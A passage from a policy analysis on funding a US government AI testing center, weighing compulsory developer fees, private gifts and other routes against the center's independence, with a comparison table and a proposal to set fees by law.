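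The fee would also have very few payers. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is only 0.6% of the average yearly spending of a company that just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion over three years. But if one company won a lawsuit against the fee or went out of business, the center would lose a fifth of its income.

### Private gifts

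Private donors can pay for work that Congress won't fund. Agencies generally need legal permission to accept gifts, and Congress has authorized nonprofit foundations to raise money for some of them. NIH has had one since the 1990s. The CHIPS and Science Act created one for the Energy Department, which Senator Chris Coons had tried to add to the Endless Frontier Act in 2021.

Passing company money through a separate nonprofit doesn't always keep the companies and the researchers apart. In 2018, NIH ended a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking. Five alcohol companies had pledged about $68 million toward the trial through a nonprofit foundation. An internal review found that NIH staff had sought the companies' support and had presented the planned study in a way that favored finding a health benefit.

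An AI developer that paid for tests of its own models could gain similar influence. A charitable foundation would usually have less to gain from a particular result, but it can stop giving at any time. The NSF safety program that Open Philanthropy helped fund, for example, had money for only two years. If the center depended on donors who worry about AI risk, a commerce secretary who disagreed with them could also dismiss its findings as advocacy.

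Gifts are better suited to temporary costs, such as a set of test computers or a year's fellowship for a visiting researcher. If the center used gifts to pay permanent salaries, donors outside government would largely decide how big it could be.

### Where money and independence conflict

| Route | Does it protect the money? | Does it protect independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone authorization | No | Yes, if the law requires the center to publish its results |
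| Report language | For one year, and only weakly | No |
| Defense authorization | No, though defense appropriators have more to spend | Little, because the Pentagon buys the models |
| Advance money | Yes, until it runs out | From appropriators, but not from the White House |
| Compulsory fees | Yes, while Congress renews them | Only if the companies can't bargain over the terms |
| Private gifts | No | Only from donors with no stake in the results |

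Funding for an office seems to last longest when a powerful group needs the office's work. Drug companies defend the FDA's fees because they want approvals, and the Pentagon would have a reason to defend an office that cleared AI models for its use. But the same groups also have reasons to push for quick and favorable decisions. OTA had no such group behind it, because few people outside Congress needed its reports. That probably made it easier for OTA to resist the Pentagon, but also easier for Congress to close the office.

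Congress could reduce this conflict by separating the payment from the test. It could charge developers according to their size, write the rates into law so the center wouldn't have to negotiate them, and require the center to publish its findings. A minimum appropriation like the one in the drug law would keep taxpayers paying part of the cost. Companies could still lobby Congress for lower rates, but they couldn't withhold payment because of a bad evaluation.

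This combination would be harder to pass than H.R. 9363, which has no fees and leaves publication optional. Compulsory fees would make a voluntary testing program more like regulation, and members of Congress have agreed much more easily on voluntary testing.
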